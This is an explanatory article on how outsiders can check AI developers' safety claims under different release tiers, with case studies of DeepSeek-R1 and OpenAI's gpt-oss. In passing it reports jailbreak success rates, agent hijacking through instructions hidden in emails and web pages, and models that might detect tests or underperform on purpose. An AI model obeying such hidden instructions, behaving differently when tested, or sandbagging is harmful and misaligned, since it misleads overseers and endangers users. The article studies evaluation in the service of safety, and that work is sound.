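# Which AI Safety Claims Outsiders Can Check When Only Part of a Model Is Released

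## Claims, artifacts and what counts as checking

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make public claims about their models' safety. A developer may say that its model refuses to help with weapons, or claim to have kept dangerous material out of the text the model learned from. Most such claims appear in a system card, sometimes called a model card, which is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its safety tests and safeguards. Regulators have begun to treat the tests in these reports as their main evidence, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper on tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful answers.

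Outsiders seldom receive everything that a claim rests on. A developer may let anyone download a model but withhold its training data, or publish test scores but keep the questions private. Whether an outsider can check a claim depends on the type of claim and on which artifacts are available. An artifact is anything from the building or testing of a model that the developer could release, such as data, code, test questions or logs.

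### Building and testing a model

A language model's core is its weights, billions of numbers that together turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a good guide to how developers arrive at those numbers, because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published the data, code and intermediate results of every stage.

The Olmo team started with the pretraining data. It cleaned a pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, scientific PDFs and other sources, then drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from that pool. The artifacts from this step are the pool, the mix and the code that selected the mix.

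The training code then ran through the mix, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the model predicted the next token a little better. The team saved copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can compare to see when an ability or habit appeared. Shorter stages on mathematics, code and long documents followed. For the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, the whole process took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors. The resulting artifacts are the checkpoints, the training code, its settings and the logs.

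Post-training turns a pretrained model, which continues text, into a useful assistant. The Olmo team trained its model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model attempts a task, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempt, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reasoning models also learn to write a chain of thought, text in which they reason before answering. Post-training produces the final checkpoint, which holds the weights that users get. It also leaves the example answers, the tasks, the grader and the record of rewards. Without these, an outsider must rely on the developer's account of what the training rewarded.

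Testing also produces artifacts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests from a public test called StrongREJECT. A trained model graded each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 could have produced a higher rate of harm from the same answers. A test score therefore means little without the questions and the grader. It also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Transcripts would let somebody else regrade the answers. System cards often provide much less. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures and found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

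### Release tiers

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the choice between open and closed with a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, programmatic, downloadable and fully open. Which claims outsiders can check depends on which artifacts they have, and five release tiers are enough for this purpose.

| Release tier | What an outsider has | What the outsider can do |
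|---|---|---|
| Report only | The system card or paper, with whatever scores the developer prints | Look for gaps and errors in the reasoning |
| Query access | The report, plus answers from a model on someone else's servers | Put new questions to the model, without seeing its weights |
| Weights | The report, plus a copy of the final weights (an open-weight model) | Run, inspect and retrain the model, usually without its training data or code |
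| Full release | Weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints (a fully open release) | Trace behavior back to the data and, with enough money, repeat the training |
| Confidential access | Unpublished artifacts that the developer shows to chosen reviewers | Compare claims with internal records, and publish what the agreement allows |

Open-weight models cause the most confusion, because developers often call them "open". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can rebuild such a model from scratch without the training code and data. Even a carefully labelled release can lack material that matters for safety claims. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sorts 17 components of a release into three classes, and a model can enter the lowest class, "Open Model", with its weights, documentation and evaluation results. The questions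 behind those results belong to the next class up, and the training datasets to the highest.

A model that outsiders can download may also be too expensive for them to run or retrain. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is free to download, but the processors needed to run it cost $200,000 or more, even at reduced numerical precision, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 cost about $2.75 million in computing time, which is cheap by industry standards but far more than most academic groups can afford. Fully open models are still being released. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a model with checkpoints from every major training stage, the data mixtures and the evaluation protocols. That model has 16 billion weights, against Llama's 405 billion, so a finding about it may not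 carry over to the largest systems.

In the confidential tier, a reviewer under an agreement may read internal records that no public release contains, but everyone else has to rely on the reviewer. Auditors also distinguish levels of access within the tiers, from black-box (outputs only) through grey-box (some internal values, or fine-tuning) to white-box (the full weights and internal computations).

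### Four kinds of claim

Suppose the system card for a hypothetical model, Heron, says that it "can break into a test server without human help." This is a presence claim, a claim that a model has a property or can do something, and one demonstration proves it. An outsider with query access might be able to check it in an afternoon if Heron's safeguards do not block the attempt.

A later sentence in the card reads, "Heron does not give working instructions for chemical weapons." This is an absence claim, a claim that a model lacks a property or cannot do something. A single counterexample would disprove it, but failed searches for one only make it more likely to be true. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that when a behavior doesn't appear in testing, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the prompt that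 brings it out. Tests of behavior therefore give only a lower bound on the harm a model could do.

"We removed documents on weapons chemistry from the pretraining data" is a process claim, a claim about how the developer built or tested the model. Heron's answers are only indirect evidence about whether it is true. If Heron answers some weapons chemistry questions correctly, the filter may have missed a few documents, or there may have been no filter. If it answers none correctly, it may have learned to refuse during post-training. The training data and the filtering code would provide most of the evidence needed to check the claim, but an outsider would still need some reason to believe that the developer actually used that data.

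The card ends with the sentence "We ran every test reported here on the version of Heron that customers use." This is an identity claim, meaning a claim that the model tested is the model released or served. If the weights are downloadable, an outsider could verify it by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from files. The developer would need to have published a checksum for the copy it tested, and the outsider would need to trust that record. A customer who can only send questions to a server can't make this check because they have no file to compare.

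Developers often combine several claims in one statement. "We filtered the data, so Heron cannot help with chemical weapons" contains a process claim and an absence claim. Even full proof of the filtering would not show that Heron cannot help with chemical weapons.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and judging

"Checking" is as loose a word as "open". Researchers usually discuss it as reproducibility, but they disagree about what that means. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) surveys well over a dozen conflicting definitions. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) sorts 101 papers on reproducibility into eight topics. For safety claims, it helps to distinguish three kinds of checking.

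Rerunning means repeating the developer's computation with the developer's own weights, questions, settings and grader. A result that matches the published one rules out invented numbers and many clerical errors, but not a fault in these artifacts, such as a grader that overlooks harmful answers, because the rerun has the same fault.

Rebuilding means reaching the result independently, with new code, new data or both. Agreement is then stronger evidence, because two separate efforts are less likely to share a mistake, but rebuilding also takes much more work. In *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026) cite an earlier attempt to reproduce the 30 most cited AI studies, which had an average success rate of 50%. They compared the results of 22 of those attempts with the quality of the papers' documentation and found that success was rarer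 where the code or the settings were poorly documented. A failed rebuild is therefore hard to interpret, because the original claim may be false or the paper may have left out a setting that mattered.

Judging means asking whether the evidence, assuming it is accurate, supports the conclusion. Gundersen separates an experiment's outcome (the raw outputs) from its analysis (error rates, for example) and its interpretation. Gundersen's example is image recognition, where many teams have reproduced the low error rates of neural networks on standard tests, but researchers continued to dispute whether those rates amount to superhuman vision, which rerunning the tests could not settle.

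Judging a result sometimes requires an artifact that isn't needed to rerun the test. If a model's training data contained the questions from a mathematics test, the model will get the same inflated score on every rerun, and only someone with the data can tell why. Ettinger and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing their training data. They note that when test questions have leaked into an open-weight model's data, further training with meaningless rewards can appear to work as well as training with correct ones.

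At other times readers can find the problem from the report alone. Anthropic reported in the model card for Claude 2, one of its early models, that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur noticed that the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but had counted prompts rather than responses. The rate per response is the one that matters in deployment, because users receive responses, but nobody can calculate it from the card without the number of responses that were more harmful than the refusal.

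### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose Heron's developer backs the claim about chemical weapons with a test of 300 independent trials, none of which produces a harmful answer. If Heron gives a harmful answer with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A model with a rate above 1% would therefore give at least one harmful answer in more than 95% of such tests, so statisticians take about 1% as the 95% upper bound on the rate.

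The general rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the "rule of three" and apply it to side effects that no patient in a trial has shown.

If Heron receives a million such requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 harmful answers a day, and the clean 300-trial test cannot rule that out. The true number may well be zero, since 1% is an upper bound, not an estimate. But a model that failed once in a thousand requests, or a thousand times a day, would still pass the test about 74% of the time. To lower the upper bound to one harmful answer a day, the developer would need three million trials with no harmful answers. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

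The 1% ceiling holds only if the trials are independent, and test prompts often come in families of paraphrases that succeed or fail together. If Heron's 300 prompts were 30 families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the standard correction would make them equivalent to about 158 independent prompts. By a rough estimate, the ceiling would nearly double.

Applying the test figure to the day's traffic requires two assumptions. The first is that the test prompts resemble real use. If all of Heron's harmful answers came from a style of request that the testers never tried, the test would put no limit on the rate in deployment. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But most of those queries were ordinary, so the prompts could still resemble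 what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' requests to check this against. The second assumption is that the model behaves the same when tested, which fails if it can recognize a test and act more carefully.

Angell and colleagues showed how much a test can miss when it tries each request only once. When they took one answer per request, always following the model's most likely wording, Olmo 3 7B answered 0.3% of the 313 requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 17.9% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. The chance of harm on any one try stayed low for many of these requests, but a model that serves millions of people generates many answers.

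Sampling on that scale takes a lot of compute. The researchers reduced the number of samples needed by altering a model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sampling from the altered version, and weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. An outsider needs the weights to use this method, and with query access alone would have to ask the same question thousands of times.

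A test that finds no harmful answers is still evidence. Kaur worked out how far a result should shift belief between two hypotheses, a harm rate of 1% and a rate of 0.5%. With 520 prompts, finding no harmful answers is 1.4 times as strong evidence as finding a single one. For rare harms, a single harmful answer is the stronger evidence, because finding none was likely under either hypothesis.

More skillful elicitation can provide evidence that more prompts cannot. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign of that quality gives an outsider about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in a fixed test for a harm at the one-in-a-thousand level. But someone has to establish the 90% figure by trying the same procedure on a model that certainly has the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that developers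 routinely build such reference models, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them.

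## DeepSeek-R1: weights and a paper without training code or data

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. The accompanying paper outlined the training, but DeepSeek kept the training code and data private. To check the paper's account, outsiders had to rebuild the method from the written description. Machine learning researchers had been doing this with one another's papers for years, and some had recorded how often it worked.

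### Rebuilding results from papers alone

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to rebuild the methods of 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Raff wrote new code for each method using only the paper, without looking at the authors' code. A rebuild generally counted as a success if it confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. Raff succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

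Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. The strongest association was with readability, measured by how many times Raff had to read the paper before completing the code. Raff reproduced every paper that needed only one reading, but failed more often with papers that omitted their hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) or gave the algorithm only as a list of terse steps. Raff had access to a computing cluster but never managed to reproduce a paper that needed one. Published code made no significant difference, but Raff deliberately avoided reading it, so this result is not an argument against publishing code.

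Help from authors mattered a great deal. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and got replies about 26. Raff rebuilt 22 of those 26, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not reply. Some of that gap may be due to selection. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) points out that authors who know their results hold up may be readier to help. All 255 attempts also reflect one person's skills and interests. Still, Raff rarely suspected that a result was false. More often, a paper seemed to lack a minor detail that made a big difference.

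The report by Pineau and colleagues describes an attempt to get such details published. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, asked authors for code, required them to complete a checklist covering details such as error bars, and invited volunteers to reproduce accepted papers. The code policy was voluntary, but the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% to 74.4% in a year. Volunteers tried to reproduce 173 papers, and reviewers assessed 84 of their reports. The organizers had no conclusive evidence that these measures improved the papers.

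Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that code sharing dropped markedly at all five in 2025. The share of papers with published weights also fell, but less sharply. They add that it is hardly possible to know from weights alone what data or training method a developer used, which is the difficulty with R1.

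Unreleased data can also hide mistakes that even a full description would not reveal. The best-studied of these is leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into a model's training. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers. They then examined the prediction of civil wars, where several papers had claimed that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, an older statistical method. Every one of those claims failed because of leakage, and once the errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. They concluded that nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers.

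### AI agents that rebuild papers

Raff's slowest successful replication took four and a half years of on-and-off work. AI agents have begun to reduce this work. *Paper2Code* (April 2025) introduced PaperCoder, which writes a full set of code from the text of a machine learning paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues put its replication rate on a public benchmark at roughly 45%. Agents have improved greatly since PaperCoder came out, so current ones probably do better.

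A replication rate for agents means something slightly different from Raff's 63.5%. *Paper2Code* describes a reproduction test on 20 papers. For ten of them, another language model graded the code against a list of requirements covering data processing, method and evaluation. Code can score well on such a list by matching the paper's description, even if it never produces the paper's numbers.

Even so, cheaper rebuilding makes a failure easier to interpret. If an agent tries 200 plausible values of a setting that the paper left out and all of them fail, the omission is much less likely to be the reason. If one succeeds, the agent has found a recipe that works, though it may not be the one DeepSeek used. But agents do not make the computing itself cheaper, and computing is a large part of the expense for a model the size of R1. They also cannot recover a dataset that DeepSeek never published.

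### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training V3 Base, a model it had already pretrained, with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the version of the paper published in *Nature* that September, reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. The paper's central claim, that the model learned to reason without human-written examples of reasoning, is a process claim.

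R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned V3 Base on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning again. It then went back to V3 Base, fine-tuned it on a larger set of examples, and applied a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek also published six smaller "distilled" models, made by training existing open-weight models on R1's outputs.

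| Artifact | What outsiders received |
|---|---|
| Final weights | R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models |
| Account of the training | An outline in January 2025, with detailed settings in the *Nature* version |
| Training code | Nothing |
| Training data | Samples only |
| Intermediate checkpoints | None of the three between V3 Base and R1, only their scores |
| Filters around DeepSeek's own service | Not part of the release |

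*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, notes what information is missing about each of these training stages. DeepSeek gave the approximate number of starting examples but not their composition, and the data for the reinforcement learning that followed were unknown. In January 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, set out to reconstruct R1. Its *Open-R1* announcement listed three open questions: how DeepSeek had selected its data, which hyperparameters worked best, and how results depended on the amount of computing and data.

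### Tests that needed only the weights

Anyone with the weights could rerun DeepSeek's benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) gives results for the six distilled models on four tests. Its scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, were all within 1.7 percentage points of DeepSeek's. The differences were larger on AIME, where the largest distilled model scored 63.0%, compared with the 70.0% DeepSeek reported.

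Hugging Face attributes the small differences to an omission in the paper. A reasoning model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers take several answers to each question and average the results. DeepSeek said it took between 4 and 64 answers per question, but not how many for each test. Hugging Face took 64 for AIME. If DeepSeek did the same, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of at most about 1.5 points, and a gap of 7 would be hard to explain by chance. If DeepSeek took only four, the standard error could be over 4 points, and chance could plausibly explain the same gap. Had DeepSeek published the number it used for AIME, readers could have judged whether chance was a plausible explanation.

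Outsiders could also run tests that DeepSeek had not. METR, an organization that measures how well AI models work on their own, lists its R1 evaluation under "No company involvement". *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that METR tested R1 on 76 tasks in areas such as hacking, software engineering and AI research. METR estimated that R1 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert 35 minutes. On a separate set of AI research problems, R1 scored at the 28th percentile of human experts. METR concluded that R1 did not introduce a new level of dangerous capability.

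That conclusion is a claim of absence, so it depends on how well METR drew out the model's abilities. METR spent less than a week adapting its agent software to R1, and the changes noticeably improved R1's performance on practice tasks. It thought further training for such work would probably improve performance more. The public weights would have allowed METR to try this, but it used a copy on another company's servers, and hosts can differ in how they run the same weights. METR also warned that its tests could not detect a model that underperformed on purpose. In June 2025, METR repeated the exercise with 131 tasks and about one day of adaptation. Its new estimate was 27 minutes, with a range of 14 to 51, so the original estimate of 35 is only approximate.

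In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. One test measured resistance to misuse using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. When tested with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

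CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which NIST defines as an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. NIST reported that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. Both figures are for the update, not the January model, but NIST describes R1-0528 as the most secure of the DeepSeek models, so there is no reason to think the original R1 would have done better.

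The figures for R1-0528 support a strong presence claim, because they show directly that it can be misused in these ways. The comparison with American models is less clear. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally rather than through DeepSeek's own service. Three of the four American models cannot be downloaded, so CAISI presumably reached them through servers where extra filters may have blocked some requests. The announcement also had a political purpose, and quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". Outsiders can test the 94% figure by downloading R1-0528 and trying published jailbreaks on it.

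DeepSeek's own safety claims came with the *Nature* version. Guo and colleagues rate R1's inherent safety as moderate, comparable with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and acknowledge that jailbreaks can make it produce dangerous content. They say a separate "risk control system" raises safety to a superior standard. Outsiders can test the first rating on the released weights. The second depends on a system that was not in the download, so it doesn't apply to R1 running on anyone else's computer. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, NIST (2026) cautioned that people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

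A later DeepSeek model shows why outsiders need tests of their own as well as reruns. In 2026 CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented processors and first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to check that it had set the model up correctly. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, V4 looked about as capable as American models two months old on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report. On the benchmarks that CAISI had fixed in advance, some of them unpublished, V4 was closer to a model eight months old. In an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%, although the two were only a point apart on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek's reported scores could all be accurate and still make the model look more capable than it is.

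### Attempts to rebuild the training

None of these tests could show how DeepSeek had trained R1. Hugging Face planned to reconstruct the training in three steps, reproducing first the distilled models, then the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally the full sequence of stages from a pretrained model.

Hugging Face's project to rebuild R1 completed its first step in May 2025. It collected 350,000 examples of R1's reasoning and trained a model with 7 billion weights on them. Compared with DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, this model scored slightly higher on AIME (52.7% against 51.3%) but 4.5 points lower on MATH-500. The result supports DeepSeek's claim that a small model can learn to reason from R1's outputs, but it provides no evidence about how R1 itself learned, because the training examples came from R1. A year later, the project's page still marked only the first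 step as complete.

Other groups went straight to the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had named its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and the formula was already public. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a grader gives each one a reward *r*. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

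Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the 4 correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets *A* = 1.73 and each wrong one *A* = −0.58. The training code then makes tokens more likely in answers with a positive *A* and less likely in those with a negative *A*. To keep training stable, a setting called the clip ratio, *ε*, limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Once a token in an answer with a positive *A* is 1 + *ε* times as likely as before, the code stops raising its probability.

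*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes an attempt to reproduce one of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning results. In addition to training R1, DeepSeek had applied its reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and reported 47% on AIME 2024. The DAPO team started from the same model, which took far less computing than rebuilding R1 would have. Its first run with standard GRPO reached only 30%. Other groups had similar trouble, which led the team to suggest that the R1 paper might have omitted critical details.

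The team then looked for the causes and changed the method one step at a time.

| Method, with each change added to those above it | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper limit on how much more likely a token can become | 38% |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Weight every token equally, instead of every answer | 42% |
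| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% |

The last change replaces questions for which all 16 answers are correct. On these questions every reward equals the mean, so every *A* in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing. Such questions become more common as the model improves. This change raised the score by 8 points, and the finished method passed DeepSeek's 47% with half as many training steps. The DAPO team published its code and its data, about 17,000 mathematics problems, so others can rerun the whole experiment.

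The initial 17-point gap may be due at least partly to training data, so it doesn't prove that DeepSeek left a technique out of its paper. The DAPO team had to collect its own problems, and DeepSeek's may have been better or more numerous. If DeepSeek had released its problems, the team could have run standard GRPO on them and seen how much of the gap remained.

The *Nature* version disclosed more of DeepSeek's settings, and some of them differed from DAPO's. One was the clip ratio (the second row of changes in the table). With the usual *ε* of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the code stops raising it. The DAPO team thought this prevented the model from exploring unusual lines of reasoning, and raised the upper limit to 0.28. Guo and colleagues also call the clip ratio crucial and warn that a low value can degrade performance, but they set it to 10 for the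 first reinforcement learning stage of R1, which would let a token at 1% rise to 11%. DeepSeek also kept a small penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, while the DAPO team removed that penalty.

These settings are for R1, not DeepSeek's experiment on Qwen, so they cannot explain the original gap, but they show how much two successful training recipes can differ. DAPO is good evidence that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can turn a pretrained model into a strong reasoner, which makes DeepSeek's account of R1 more believable. It cannot establish that DeepSeek made R1 that way, because the DAPO team could have obtained the same results even if DeepSeek had secretly used a different method.

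Alibaba has not published the training data for Qwen2.5, so outsiders cannot rule out that it contained some of the AIME problems. Simple memorization is unlikely, though, because the Qwen model scored near zero before the DAPO training. For R1 itself, outsiders can avoid this problem with only the weights by testing the model on problems written after January 2025.

### What only DeepSeek's records could settle

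The *Nature* version made the process claims more precise, but outsiders still cannot check most of them. Guo and colleagues report that they trained the helpfulness grader on 66,000 pairs of answers and the safety grader on 106,000 labelled prompts. They also give AIME scores for three intermediate versions of R1. The score fell to 59.0% after the first fine-tuning and recovered to 74.0% after the reinforcement learning that followed. Outsiders can test R1-Zero and the final R1, but they have to trust the intermediate scores, which are the best evidence of what each stage contributed. They could have verified those scores if DeepSeek had published the three checkpoints.

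The claim about R1-Zero depends on data from an even earlier stage, pretraining. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of reasoning between pretraining and reinforcement learning, but V3 Base's pretraining text may have contained a great deal of worked reasoning. Guo and colleagues themselves conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for reasoning. Researchers would need the pretraining data to investigate how much of R1-Zero's skill reinforcement learning created and how much it drew out of the base model. They can study this question in fully open models, but not in R1.

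The same data would help show whether DeepSeek trained on answers from other companies' models. The paper reports training on output from DeepSeek's own models, such as their judgments of the pairs of answers used for the helpfulness grader. If R1 sometimes writes like a rival's chatbot, DeepSeek could have collected the rival's answers on purpose, or the web pages in its pretraining data could have contained chatbot text, as many now do. An outsider cannot tell from the weights which explanation is right. Even the full dataset might not be enough, since an outsider would also need records of where each document came from and some assurance that DeepSeek had removed nothing.

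Outsiders can partly check the training cost. A revised preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 processors for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, plus another 5,000 processor-hours to create fine-tuning data. That adds up to about 147,000 processor-hours, or about $295,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour. The preprint also gives R1's training time as about four days, or 96 hours, which is slightly inconsistent with the 80-hour figure.

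An engineer could also check whether the figure for R1-Zero is physically possible. The *Nature* version gives 10,400 training steps with 512 answers each, so a run of 198 hours leaves about 69 seconds per step. Someone with the weights and similar hardware could test whether 512 processors can generate and learn from that many long answers in that time. The stated figure would be wrong if they could not and plausible if they could, but only for the final runs. The total excludes the pretraining of V3 Base, staff costs, and the preparatory experiments, which *DeepSeek-R1* says DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with different processors. An outsider would need the company's computing logs and accounts, including those for failed runs, to work out the full cost of R1.

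## gpt-oss: the claim that fine-tuning could not make it highly dangerous

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Tests of the released version therefore reveal little about what a determined attacker could turn it into. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for harm to try to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

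### What OpenAI claimed

OpenAI classifies its models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is rated "High" if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could find elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that "even with robust fine-tuning" gpt-oss-120b "did not reach High capability" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not try to raise the model's self-improvement abilities, which it considered far below High. The statement about High capability is an absence claim, and it is unusually broad because it covers every version that an attacker with the assumed resources could make from the weights.

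OpenAI also claimed that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. This claim covers only biology, and it compares gpt-oss with existing open models, so it could be true even if gpt-oss were very dangerous, as long as equally dangerous open models were already available.

### How OpenAI tested it

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment, which they ran at OpenAI, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further.

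The team used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software. Part of the training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. The team also trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking exercises. It compared both versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

The biology results varied widely between tests. OpenAI's expert scores come from scientists with PhDs, and a "consensus" score uses the experts' most common answer.

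| Biology test | Expert scores | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, on errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

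The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and scored lower on the other three. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, where the model scored about the same as o3 on average. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a browser.

Fine-tuning helped even less in cybersecurity. On professional-level hacking exercises, the score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed 3 points below o3's. None of the models completed an attack on any of five simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon. The team tried several other ways to improve the model's hacking, but none added more than four points. This is reasonable evidence that an attacker would not find large gains quickly.

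To test its claim about other open models, OpenAI evaluated DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss-120b did significantly better than all three, even before the harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss-120b's lead, which strengthens OpenAI's case.

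The case also depended partly on timing, because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing. Until then, OpenAI's main comparison was R1-0528, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b had beaten by about 3 to 5 points in the tests with SecureBio.

Wallace and colleagues also state that the near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b they fine-tuned had capabilities similar to those of the released model. Outsiders cannot compare the two because OpenAI published only the final weights.

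### What OpenAI released and withheld

| Artifact | What outsiders received |
|---|---|
| Weights | Both gpt-oss models, but neither of the harmful fine-tuned versions |
| Account of the experiment | A model card and a research paper, with the method in outline |
| Fine-tuning data | A general description that names some public datasets |
| Training software | Not the internal software used for the fine-tuning |
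| Thresholds for High | Expert scores on individual tests, but no rule for reaching a verdict |

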